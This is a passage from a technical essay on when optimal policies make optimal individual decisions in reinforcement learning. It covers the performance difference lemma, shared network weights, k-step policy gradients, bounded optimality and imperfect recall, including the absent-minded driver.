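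*A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* identifies updating consistency as the exact condition that rules this out. Roughly, it requires later beliefs to follow from earlier ones by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. A lone agent with perfect recall satisfies it if its beliefs match the true probabilities, but a trained critic network may not, because its errors at different steps can be inconsistent with each other.

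The principle does not strictly require perfect recall. Kline's *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games* gives weaker conditions under which the usual relations between equilibrium concepts still hold. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) distinguishes perfect recall from *sufficient recall*, where the agent remembers enough to make an optimal choice.

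They split a problem in two at a "bridge", the set of variables that carry the effects of the earlier part into the later one. The later decision rules can be solved first if the bridge adds no information about later rewards once we know the later decisions and what the agent sees when making them. In their example, a consumer saves in one period and spends in the next, and the savings balance is all the consumer needs to know in the second period. If past consumption forms a habit that makes later consumption less satisfying, the bridge must also include past consumption.

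The split also reduces the computation needed. With 1,000 possible policies for each half and 10 possible values of the bridge, a naive search compares a million combinations, while solving the later half first takes about 11,000 evaluations. A coding agent's summary of its own work is a bridge of this kind, and it only needs to preserve the parts of the history that still affect the reward.

If the horizon is neither finite nor discounted, a policy can be suboptimal even though changing any single decision would not improve it. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B forever, and earns 1 if it chooses B infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A earns 0, and so does switching to B any finite number of times. Backward induction can't rule out this policy because there is no last step to start from.

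According to *Does backwards induction imply subgame perfection*, the principle holds when each player moves only finitely often or when payoffs are "continuous at infinity", meaning that events far enough in the future hardly matter. Discounting has this effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, all discounted rewards after the first thousand steps total less than 0.005. So any change that gains more than 0.005 must gain something within those thousand steps, where backward induction works. Most language-model agents have a step limit, so they satisfy this requirement more easily than the other two.

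### The performance difference lemma

Both arguments follow from one equation, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for discounted problems. For episodes of limited length without discounting, the *performance difference lemma* is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_h d^{\pi'}(h) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h)\, A^\pi(h,a).$$

One can compare a new policy with an old one by running the new policy and adding up the advantages of its actions under the old policy. An action's advantage is the expected reward plus the old policy's value at the next step, minus the old policy's value at the current step. This comparison works because the intermediate values cancel over a whole episode, leaving the new policy's expected total reward minus the old policy's value at the start.

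The two-step problem in which the second step sees the first illustrates the equation, with "A, then always A" as the old policy and "B, then copy" as the new one. Under the old policy, choosing B at the start has an advantage of $0 - 1 = -1$, and choosing B again has an advantage of $2 - 0 = 2$. These sum to 1, which is the new policy's return of 2 minus the old policy's return of 1. A better policy can therefore begin with an action that has a negative advantage under the old one.

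If no action has a positive advantage anywhere, every term on the right is zero or negative, so no policy does better than $\pi$. This is the one-step deviation principle again. If $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ at a single point, only that point contributes, and the equation reduces to the one for a single changed decision.

The lemma is still in use. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) adds a term to it for a regulariser, a quantity that depends on the policy's own action probabilities. When training includes such a term, the best decision has to account for it and may be a spread of probabilities over several actions instead of one certain action.

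The weights in the lemma come from the new policy, $d^{\pi'}$, whereas the policy gradient uses the visits of the current one, $d^\pi$. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total improvement still available at the points the agent visits, $\sum_h d^\pi(h) \max_a A^\pi(h,a)$. If $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy and $\pi$ gives positive probability to every point that $\pi^*$ visits, then

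$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon \cdot \max_h \frac{d^{\pi^*}(h)}{d^\pi(h)}.$$

Suppose an agent in the two-step problem starts with B in 1% of episodes and always chooses A at the second step. Its return is 0.99, which is 1.01 short of the best policy's. But $\varepsilon$ is only 0.03, because the large error occurs at a point the agent seldom reaches. The ratio of visits there is 100, so the bound is 3, which is correct but loose. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) makes the same point about gradients. When a policy stores separate action probabilities for each state, a small gradient implies that the policy is nearly optimal only if its visits adequately cover those of some optimal policy.

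### What training must supply

The premises so far concern the agent and its environment. A trained agent will have the properties of the best policy only if training also uses the right objective and finds the policy that maximizes it. The objective must be the same return used to judge the agent's decisions, including any penalties for length or style.

Getting there is harder, because the average return can have local optima like "A, A". Bhandari and Russo looked for conditions under which it has no bad ones. For a current policy $\pi$ they consider a one-step problem, which is to choose a policy $\pi'$ that maximises

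$$\sum_h d^\pi(h) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h)\, Q^\pi(h,a).$$

The agent uses $\pi'$ for one action and $\pi$ afterwards. By the policy gradient theorem, this expression has the same gradient at $\pi' = \pi$ as the full return $J$. Gradient training on whole episodes therefore stalls at the same *stationary points* as training on the one-step problem. At these points, no small change of the weights raises the objective to first order.

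Bhandari and Russo study problems with fully observed states and discounted costs. They prove that if the objective is differentiable and three conditions hold, every stationary point of the full problem is globally optimal.

*The policy class is closed under policy improvement.* If the network can represent a policy, it must also be able to represent the policy that chooses the best action at every state, assuming the original policy is followed afterwards.

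Gradient training can miss the best policy even when the network can represent it, as the paper's example with two states, left and right, shows. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. The agent chooses right with the same probability in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing left costs 10 from the left state, while always choosing right costs 2. But if the agent otherwise always chooses left, a single step to the right raises the cost to 11.9, because moving back costs another 2. Choosing the best action in each state, given that the agent chooses left afterward, would mean staying put in both states, which no single probability can express. Gradient training that starts near "always left" ends there.

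However, closure can hold even when a policy can't set each decision independently. In an optimal stopping problem, where the agent accepts or rejects a series of offers, a policy might apply one acceptance threshold to all offers made under the same market condition. The best response to any such policy is to accept exactly those offers that exceed the expected value of continuing. This is also a threshold rule, so closure holds.

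*Starts are exploratory.* Episodes must have some chance of starting in every state that the best policy visits. Bhandari and Russo give the example of a row of states where the agent always starts at the left end. Only the state at the far right has no penalty, and the states in between have a larger penalty than the left end. "Always move left" is a local optimum, because one step to the right increases the penalty and the agent gets no information from states further along. Acting randomly doesn't solve the problem in practice. Kakade and Langford calculate that a random policy needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal in a similar row of 50 states, where two actions lead left and one leads right.

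*The one-step problem has no bad stationary points.* When the later policy is fixed, gradient steps must lead to the best action. If the agent stores a separate list of action probabilities for each state, the one-step objective is linear in those probabilities, so the condition always holds. For a neural network, the condition isn't guaranteed and has to be assumed.

The proof starts at a stationary point, where the policy solves the one-step problem among the policies the network can represent. Closure implies that it also solves this problem among all policies, so no action has a positive advantage in the states the agent visits. Exploratory starts ensure that these include every state the best policy visits. The performance difference lemma then implies that the best policy is no better than the current one.

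For problems with a fixed number of steps and separate parameters for each step, Bhandari and Russo replace closure with the weaker requirement that the policy class contain an optimal policy. The proof is again by backward induction. It requires that episodes sometimes start at later steps, and that the one-step problem have no suboptimal stationary points when all later decisions are optimal. This result doesn't cover language models, because they use the same weights at every step.

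Bhandari and Russo expect large neural networks to be approximately closed under improvement. If the best one-step improvement the network can represent falls short of the best possible one by at most $\epsilon$, they bound the loss at any stationary point by $\kappa\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, provided that the one-step problem still has no bad stationary points. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the starting states cover the important ones. The bound is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it equals 1, the full range of average cost per step when costs lie between 0 and 1. *Policy Search* (2013) derives a related guarantee for local optima, where the loss comes from the limits of the policy class and from incomplete optimisation, both multiplied by a mismatch factor.

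These theorems describe the shape of the objective and assume exact gradients. In practice, training estimates gradients from a limited number of episodes. Language models also compute action probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives any action a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Bhandari and Russo point out that their theorem does not meaningfully apply to softmax policies without a regulariser, because otherwise the optimum typically lies at infinitely large weights and the objective has no stationary points.

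Progress can also become extremely slow. In a two-state example with softmax policies, Kakade and Langford found that learning in one state reduced the probability of being in the other from 0.2 to about $10^{-7}$. Performance then plateaued for a long time, although a much better policy was available.

Their remedy, *conservative policy iteration*, restarts the agent from a chosen distribution of states and mixes a small share of an improved policy into the current one at each update. If rewards are at most 1 and the target accuracy is 0.1, it stops within 7,200 updates with high probability. At that point, no policy has an advantage of 0.2 or more over the final policy, averaged across the states the agent visits from those restarts. How close the final policy comes to the best one depends on how well the restarts cover the states the best policy visits.

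### The premises together

In the table, "joint to sequential" refers to the argument that the best policy also makes optimal decisions at the points it visits, and "sequential to joint" refers to the one-step deviation principle.

| Premise | Where it matters | What would violate it in a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Free decision rules | Joint to sequential | The same weights produce many decisions, so correcting one changes others |
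| A goal that stays fixed during the episode | Both directions | The agent weighs rewards differently halfway through |
| A world that reacts only to actions | Both directions | Someone predicts the agent's policy and responds to the prediction |
| A positive chance of reaching the decision point | Joint to sequential | The situation never comes up when the agent follows its policy |
| Perfect recall or a fully observed state | Sequential to joint | A summary or a limited context drops a fact that still matters |
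| Good decisions at unvisited points | Sequential to joint | The agent avoids an option because it would handle the aftermath badly |
| A finite or discounted horizon | Sequential to joint | The agent runs without end, and only its behaviour in the limit counts |
| The right objective | Training | The agent learns to predict recorded actions, or the score omits something the developers want |
| Closure under policy improvement | Training | The network cannot represent the improved decisions all at once |
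| Exploratory starts | Training | Every episode begins at the task description, and important later situations are rare |
| No bad stationary points in the one-step problem | Training | The network gets stuck before finding the best action, even with later behaviour fixed |
| An optimiser that reaches the optimum | Training | Training stops on a plateau, or noisy credit for single steps hides the direction of improvement |

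## Decisions that share weights cannot be changed separately

To prove that the best policy makes no mistakes at the points it visits, we first change one decision rule and keep the others the same. Training can't do this directly to a neural network, because the decision rules share the weights that training changes.

### Two senses of factorisation

The probability of a whole episode always splits into one part per step. By the chain rule of probability,

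$$P(\tau) = P(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The agent's policy supplies the factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, and the environment supplies the rest. This split holds for every policy, even one with a single parameter, so it doesn't show that one factor can be changed without changing the others.

Free decision rules require something stronger, which is a property of the whole set of policies the agent could have. If $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules available at decision point $h$, the rules are free when the set of available policies is the product

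$$\Pi = \prod_h \Pi_h,$$

so that any rule at one point can be combined with any rules at the others. A network with weights $\theta$ can produce only the policies $\pi_\theta$, which usually make up a small part of that product.

Suppose an episode consists of one decision. In 90% of episodes the agent is in situation X, where action L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0. In the other 10% it is in situation Y, where L gives 0 and R gives 3. The agent observes which situation it is in. If it could choose its action in each situation separately, it would choose L in X and R in Y, for an average reward of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$.

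Now suppose the network has only one adjustable number, the probability $p$ of choosing R, and uses it in both situations. Its average return is

$$J = 0.9(1-p) + 0.1 \times 3p = 0.9 - 0.6p.$$

The best setting is $p = 0$. "Always L" earns 0.9 and "always R" earns 0.3, so "always L" is jointly optimal among the policies this agent could have. It still chooses the wrong action in Y, where R has an advantage of 3. According to the equation for a single changed decision, correcting this mistake would gain $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, but the correction also switches the action in X, which loses 0.9.

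The policy gradient contains the same conflict. X contributes $-0.9$ to the derivative with respect to $p$, and Y contributes $+0.3$. If each situation had its own probability, each contribution would move that probability in the right direction. Because they share $p$, the contributions add up to $-0.6$, and $p$ moves in the right direction for X, the more common situation, and the wrong direction for Y. When training settles where the gradient is zero, the contributions to each shared weight have to cancel, but none of them has to be zero.

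An agent that could not tell X from Y would behave the same way. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) treats both cases as *state aggregation*, in which a policy must act alike in every state of a group. The grouping may come from a need to save computation or from limits on what the agent observes. The two cases differ in whether the agent makes a mistake. If the agent cannot see the difference, X and Y are one decision point, and L is right because it is worth 0.9 there and R is worth 0.3. If the agent can read the difference in its history, X and Y are two decision points, and L is wrong at one of them. To do better, the first agent needs more information, and the second needs a more flexible network.

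### Diagrams with a node for every decision rule

Causal influence diagrams make the assumption of free rules visible. An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph, with different kinds of node for chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value at the other end when it decides. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends these diagrams to *mechanised graphs*, which give every variable an extra parent node representing the rule or probability distribution that generates it. The extra parent of a decision is its decision rule. In this literature, a decision rule specifies how the agent decides for everything it might observe at a step, so it combines the rules of many decision points.

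An arrow between two of the extra nodes means that one rule matters for choosing the other. In the two-step A/B problem, the best rule for the first step depends on the rule for the second. If the agent sees its first choice, the best second rule doesn't depend on the first rule, so there is only one arrow. If it can't see its first choice, each rule depends on the other and the arrows form a cycle. Hammond and colleagues define sufficient recall as the absence of such cycles among an agent's own rules. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) calls problems without these cycles soluble, because one can choose an optimal rule for a decision without knowing the rules for earlier decisions.

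Hammond and colleagues define a rule as a best response by comparing the expected payoffs of all possible rules for that decision while the other rules stay fixed. This comparison makes sense only if each rule node can take any value regardless of the others' values.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) states this requirement explicitly. The paper presents a method for finding out by experiment which parts of a system are agents, and defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on slippery ice chooses between going left and right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the cheese is instead placed mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, its decision rule changes. To guarantee that the method recovers the correct diagram, the paper assumes that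 an experimenter can set each rule node to any deterministic function from the decision's inputs to its outcomes.

The network with one shared number fails this condition within a single decision. Its input has two values, X and Y, so there are four deterministic functions from inputs to actions, but the network can produce only "always L" and "always R". Drawing separate rule nodes for X and Y wouldn't help, because choosing L on input X rules out choosing R on input Y. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another.

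An arrow between the two rule nodes cannot represent the shared weight. An arrow between rules in a mechanised graph means that an agent picks one rule in light of the other, and an experimenter can remove that influence by holding the other rule fixed. In the shared network, holding the rule for X fixed also fixes the rule for Y, so the agent has no choice of rule left to make for Y.

A closer model comes from work on forgetful agents. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) considers a driver who cannot remember whether she has already passed an exit. She must use the same rule at both exits, so the graph has one rule node with an arrow to each decision. Each arrow represents an independent draw from the same distribution, so she can act differently at the two exits only if the rule is random.

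That construction requires the two decisions to have the same possible inputs and the same possible actions. Perfect recall excludes this, because an agent that remembers everything has more possible inputs at the later decision. A language model's decisions can share weights even with perfect recall, because one network reads histories of any length. We can represent this case by adding a node $\theta$ for the weights, with an arrow to every rule node, and making each rule a fixed function of $\theta$. We could then intervene on $\theta$, but intervening on one rule alone might describe an agent that no setting of the network's weights can produce.

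This picture also fits the way Kenton and colleagues treat trained systems. They usually count the training process as part of the agent, because training adapts to a changed world and a policy with frozen weights doesn't. Training selects a setting of the weights. So even if the arrangement of the rule nodes permits choosing the last rule first, a developer can't train the last decision and then leave it alone, because training an earlier decision changes the weights that both use.

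### A better policy that training cannot reach

In Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem, gradient training can miss the best policy even though the network can represent it. DeWeese and Qu use the same problem to explain why. As before, the penalty per step is 1 for staying left, 0 for staying right and 2 for moving, and the agent goes right with the same probability, $\theta$, in both states. The discount factor is now 0.8, and the agent starts on the left in 60% of episodes and on the right in 40%.

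An agent that always goes left incurs a total penalty of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ from the left state. From the right state, it incurs 2 for moving and then 5 from the next step on, for a total of $2 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$. Its average penalty is 5.4. An agent that always goes right incurs 2 from the left state and nothing from the right, for an average of 1.2. Going right is the best action in both states, so no policy does better than always going right, even one with separate rules for the two states.

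Suppose the agent currently always goes left, and consider a single step to the right followed by a return to the old policy.

| State | Cost of going left now | Cost of going right once | Difference | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | $2 + 0.8 \times 6 = 6.8$ | $+1.8$ | 4.6 |
| Right | 6 | $0 + 0.8 \times 6 = 4.8$ | $-1.2$ | 0.4 |

The last column shows how much time the agent spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. An agent that always goes left is in the right state only if it starts there, so the value for the right state is 0.4 out of a total of 5.

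Going left is a mistake in the right state, and an agent with a separate rule for each state could correct it. The agent would then stay put in both states, which lowers the average cost from 5.4 to 3. After that correction, moving right from the left state costs 2 in total, while staying costs 5, so changing the left state's rule as well lowers the average to 1.2. With separate rules, the agent can therefore get from the bad policy to the best one by changing one rule at a time, and each change is an improvement.

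A shared $\theta$ closes this path because it makes both changes at once. Near $\theta = 0$, the slope of the average cost is $4.6 \times 1.8 - 0.4 \times 1.2 = 7.8$, so going right slightly more often makes things worse. Working out the cost for every value of $\theta$ gives

$$J(\theta) = 5.4 + 7.8\,\theta - 12\,\theta^2.$$

The cost rises until $\theta$ reaches 0.325, then falls. Gradient training that starts below 0.325 therefore ends at "always left", where the cost is 4.5 times the minimum. Training that starts from a fair coin flip ($\theta = 0.5$) finds the best policy.

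Training fails here to find the best available policy, which contains no mistake, whereas in the X/Y example it finds the best available policy, but that policy contains a mistake.

DeWeese and Qu attribute the problem to a random policy drawing each action independently. The chance of going right at two given steps is then $\theta^2$, which is negligible next to $\theta$ when $\theta$ is tiny. The derivative at $\theta = 0$ therefore depends only on episodes with at most one step to the right. But going right helps only if the agent stays there for a while, so the episodes where it helps don't affect the gradient.

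### Keeping one choice for several steps

Their remedy is to make the agent's random choices last longer. The agent has a probability for each deterministic policy it is allowed to use, rather than for each action. In this example, the policies are "always left" and "always right". Ordinary training in effect draws a policy from this distribution at every step. In the *k-step policy gradient*, the agent draws a policy, follows it for $k$ steps, and then draws again.

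The corresponding action-value, $Q^{k}(s, \pi')$, is the expected cost of following the deterministic policy $\pi'$ for $k$ steps from state $s$ and then going back to random draws. It takes the place of the ordinary $Q$ in the policy gradient theorem, and the gradient acts on the probabilities of whole policies:

$$\nabla J^{k} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^{k}(s,\pi')\,\nabla \log \tilde\pi(\pi')\,\big].$$

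Here $\tilde\pi(\pi')$ is the probability of drawing $\pi'$, and the average is a discounted average over the states in which the agent makes a new draw. When $k = 1$, this is the usual formula.

In the two-state problem, an agent that goes right for $k$ steps from the left state and then returns to "always left" has a cost of $2 + 0.8^k \times 6$, which is 0.84 more than staying left when $k = 2$ but only 0.07 more when $k = 3$. From the right state, going right for three steps lowers the cost by 2.93. When the states are weighted by visits, the slope at "always left" is about 1.1 for $k = 2$ and about $-1.1$ for $k = 3$. Training with $k = 3$ therefore moves away from "always left", as DeWeese and Qu also found in simulation.

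As $k$ grows, the procedure approaches drawing a policy once at the start and never redrawing it. Game theorists call this a mixed policy, and Fox and colleagues contrast it with a behavioural policy, which draws independently at each decision. For the two-state agent, the average cost under a mixed policy is $5.4(1-\theta) + 1.2\,\theta$, which falls linearly as $\theta$ increases and so has no local minimum at $\theta = 0$.

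DeWeese and Qu prove that this works in general. If training with the $k$-step gradient comes to rest at a point where the gradient is zero, or at a local minimum on the boundary, the expected cost of drawing one deterministic policy and keeping it exceeds the cost of the best allowed deterministic policy by at most

$$8\,\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step. For smooth objectives, they also show that gradient descent approaches this guarantee at a rate proportional to one over the number of updates.

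The bound is loose in the example. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $g_{\max} = 2$, it equals $80 \times 0.8^k$. This first falls below the 4.2 gap between the two policies at $k = 14$, although training escapes at $k = 3$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $k$ has to reach 368 before the bound is under a tenth of the full range of possible costs. The $k$-step values also take more computation as $k$ grows.

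The theorem's assumption about training is a more serious limit for neural networks. The set of allowed deterministic policies can be as restricted as one likes, but the training procedure must be able to represent every probability distribution over that set. In effect, DeWeese and Qu no longer assume that decision rules can be chosen freely, but they assume that the probabilities of whole policies can be. This is easy with two policies, but the agent with five binary choices would already need about 2.1 billion probabilities, and a language model has no separate number for each policy it could follow. DeWeese and Qu suggest that diffusion models, a type of generative network, might represent such distributions, but their results are theoretical, with small simulations.

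Two of those simulations concern agents that share a goal but can't fully observe each other. In one, two agents each choose 0 or 1 while seeing only their own previous number. Matching on 1 earns a larger reward than matching on 0, and switching carries a penalty. If both always choose 0, ordinary gradients keep them there at a discounted cost of $-24.2$, although always choosing 1 would give $-95.8$ (negative costs are gains). The $k$-step gradient first points towards "always 1" at $k = 3$. In the other simulation, the agents have to leave a pair of buttons that gives a moderate reward and walk to a better pair, which requires $k = 7$. In both, $k$ has to be large enough for the gains from the new behaviour to outweigh the initial loss from switching to it.

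The $k$-step gradient doesn't help in the X/Y example, because "Always L" is already the best deterministic policy the network can represent, and keeping a choice for longer doesn't let the network choose differently in Y.

### Earlier bounds and experiments

Before this work, theory had mostly measured the loss from grouping states by how much the grouped states differ. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, defines $\epsilon$ as the most that the value of an action can differ between two states in the same group. If episodes start in sufficiently varied states, any policy at which the gradient gives no direction of improvement loses at most $\epsilon$ per period compared with the best unrestricted policy. The earlier bound by Bhandari and Russo also grew with the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

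Approximate policy iteration, an older method, doesn't have this protection. It fits an estimate of the value function and then switches to the actions with the highest estimated value. Russo gives an example in which its loss per period grows in proportion to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is a hundred times $\epsilon$ when the discount factor is 0.99. The difference comes from what each method optimises rather than from the grouping, since both can represent the same policies. Approximate policy iteration minimises prediction errors that may have little to do with the decision, while the policy gradient works on the return itself. Russo shows that a version of policy iteration becomes equivalent to a policy gradient method once it weights errors by how often the current policy visits each state and also changes the policy gradually; the weighting alone isn't enough.

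In the two-state problem, going right costs 2 from the left state and nothing from the right state, and leads to the same state from both. So $\epsilon$ is 2, the full range of costs in one step, and Russo's bound rules nothing out. "Always left" loses $0.2 \times 4.2 = 0.84$ per period. The bound is useful when a network groups similar situations, but much less so when it groups situations that call for opposite actions.

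Experiments have also raised doubts about training many parts together. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) trained small networks made of several modules and found that modules that learn easily alone can prevent each other from learning. One test used a module with 94 weights that had to reproduce its input, one of ten symbols, after passing it through four hidden units. When several such modules were chained, training time grew roughly tenfold with each added module. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient computations. When all the modules shared the same weights, training time grew at a similar rate and was even longer.

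Glasmachers then placed these modules on top of an ordinary network for recognising handwritten digits, which classified about 99.3% of images correctly on its own. One extra module made training slower and the result slightly worse. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits. With three, one run in ten did, and with four none did. Starting from a digit network with well-tuned filters didn't help much.

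In a third experiment, closer to an agent, a simulated robot on a small grid had to plan five moves in advance. One module learned to predict the results of moves, and another chose moves using those predictions. Trained together, they solved the task in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled on turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Either module learned without trouble when the other was already correct.

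The planner in this experiment stored separate probabilities for each of the five moves, so the moves did not share a rule. The failures occurred because the predictor and the planner each depended on the other already working well. The predictor learned only about moves the robot tried, and the planner chose moves that the untrained predictor rated highly. Training the predictor first on random moves solved the problem, although Glasmachers points out that random exploration is often inefficient.

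The networks in these experiments were tiny and started from random weights. Glasmachers called the tasks somewhat contrived and left open whether the limits would appear in practical systems. Developers have since made end-to-end training work in far larger networks, and a language-model agent learns to predict text and follow instructions before reinforcement learning begins, so its components rarely have to learn from scratch while depending on other untrained components. The experiments still show that joint training can fail to find a solution even when the network can represent it and every part has the same objective.

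### Optimal programs instead of optimal actions

One can object that "always L" is not a mistake in Y, because the network cannot choose R there without also choosing R in X, so it passed up no better option. Russell and Subramanian provide the theory behind this objection in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They argue that artificial intelligence had long aimed at perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best action at every instant given its information. Choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so no real agent can meet this standard outside trivial environments.

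Russell and Subramanian also reject two weaker standards. An agent with *calculative rationality* eventually computes the action that would have been best when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take $10^{50}$ times too long. *Metalevel rationality* requires the best combination of computation and action at each decision, but finding that combination also takes computation and may be harder than the original problem.

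Russell and Subramanian's own standard, *bounded optimality*, applies to the program. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its hardware can run would do better in its environment. They prefer to judge programs because designers control the program, which generates the actions. If we treat the network's structure as the hardware and its weights as the program, bounded optimality is joint optimality among the policies $\pi_\theta$, which "Always L" satisfies.

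A theorem about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows that limits on a program can change which behaviour is optimal. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. When players without such limits know how many rounds there will be, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Defection is best in the last round, so cooperating in the round before gains nothing, and so on back to the start. But if the players are simple machines with fewer internal states than an exponential function of the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. An analysis of one action at a time would miss this effect.

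The objection offers a persuasive standard for judging a fixed network. It would be unreasonable to prefer "always R" just because it acts correctly in Y. But bounded optimality judges only the policy as a whole, so the best policy can still include decisions that aren't the best in their situations. Someone who predicts the agent's behaviour by working out the best action in each situation will still be wrong about Y.

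Shared weights can produce policies that are not bounded-optimal. In the two-state problem, "always left" is not bounded-optimal because the same network can represent "always right", which is a better policy, so the failure is in the training.

Developers also choose the network's structure. Giving the network a separate rule for Y would gain 0.3 per episode, which is the advantage of R in Y multiplied by how often Y occurs. Testing single decisions helps find such gains, even when the agent, as built, could not have acted differently.

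### How much the constraint matters in large networks

A language model has too few weights to set its decision independently for every possible history. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different texts of ten tokens, while a network with a trillion weights has $10^{12}$ numbers to adjust. However, most of those texts never occur, and many of the rest call for similar actions. The network only needs to act correctly in the situations that do arise, and a larger network is better able to do so. Bhandari and Russo expect large networks to be approximately closed under policy improvement, which amounts to a guess that mistakes like the one in Y become small or rare.

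Sharing weights also makes learning possible. An agent rarely sees the same long history twice, so if each history had a separate rule, the agent would learn nothing from one software fault about how to handle the next. The effect that spoils the decision in Y would help if L were right in both situations, because the agent would then learn what to do in Y mostly from its experience of X.

Adding weights to a network can remove a limit on what it can represent without removing interference during training. Suppose the network in the X/Y example has two weights, $b$ and $w$, and chooses R with probability $\sigma(b)$ in X and $\sigma(b+w)$ in Y, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weight $b$ affects both situations and $w$ affects only Y. The network's decision rules are therefore free for practical purposes, because it can combine any probability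 in X with any probability in Y, apart from exact zeros and ones.

If training starts at $b = w = 0$, the agent initially chooses R half the time in both situations. The gradient is $-0.15$ for $b$ and $+0.075$ for $w$, so the sum $b + w$, which determines the action in Y, falls at first. If training follows the gradient in small steps, the probability of R in Y drops from 0.5 to about 0.37, even though R is the right action there. This probability begins to recover once the agent chooses L in X about 80% of the time, because X then contributes less to the gradient. With enough further training, the agent almost always chooses R in Y.

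If a developer stopped training midway, the agent would have a higher return than at the start but a worse decision rule for Y. This interference is temporary in the example. In practice it may last, because training budgets are limited and situations like Y may occur too rarely for training to reverse the damage before the run ends.

The formal examples and small experiments above can't show how often this happens in the networks behind current agents. Glasmachers used modules with fewer than a hundred weights, and DeWeese and Qu's multi-agent simulations have at most nine joint states. Results from language-model agents are harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the score of Golubev and colleagues' repair agent, so an agent with a single set of weights can still improve a lot across many kinds of decision. But in Zhu and colleagues' coding task, the step scores fell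 during training. Interference between steps could explain the drop, but so could a step score that doesn't measure what the return rewards, or credit assigned to the wrong steps.

A developer could separate these explanations by giving one kind of decision its own weights. For example, they could copy a trained repair agent, train the copy only on whether to run a test before editing, and use it only for that decision, leaving the rest to the original network. If the pass rate rose, the original would have been making a correctable mistake in that decision. Applying the same extra training to the shared network would then show how much of the gain remains when the training also affects the other decisions.

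## Agents that forget what they knew

The network in the X/Y example could distinguish the two situations but still had to treat them alike. A forgetful agent has lost the information that separated two situations, so they become a single decision point. Language-model agents forget by design, because software cuts or summarises long histories and the agent makes later decisions without the missing parts.

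### Imperfect recall and absentmindedness

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines an agent's experience as the sequence of decision points it has passed through and the actions it took there. An agent has *imperfect recall* if it cannot tell apart two situations it reached through different experiences. *Conditional Recall* (2025) divides perfect recall into three independent properties: the agent never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart.

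The agent in the blind A/B problem lacks the first property. An *absentminded* agent lacks the third, because it can reach the same decision point twice in one episode without noticing. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that an agent that knows how many actions have been taken cannot be absentminded, even if it has forgotten everything else.

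The distinction matters because the proof that the best policy makes no mistakes at visited points assumed that an episode passes through each decision point at most once, which isn't true for absentminded agents.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man in a bar plans his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

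He has one decision point and therefore one rule, the probability $p$ of continuing. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so

$$J(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The driver earns 0 if he always exits, 1 if he always continues, and 1.25 on average if he flips a coin at each exit. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the slope of his average payoff is $4 - 6p$. This is zero at $p = 2/3$, which gives him his highest average payoff, $4/3$.

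An agent that isn't absentminded never needs to randomise like this. Its average return is linear in the action probabilities at each decision point, so it can move all the probability to the best action without losing anything. The driver's average return has a squared term because $p$ enters twice in one trip. Choosing a fixed plan at random in the bar would not help him, because the two fixed plans earn 0 and 1, so any mixture of them earns at most 1 on average.

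### The paradox

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. He plans never to exit, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would earn 0 or 4, an average of 2, so he wants to abandon the plan. His goals have not changed, and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. If he always acted on this reasoning, he would leave at the first exit and earn 0.

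Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so at any given exit the chance that it is the first is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5$. If he now picks a new probability $p$ for the rest of the trip, he expects

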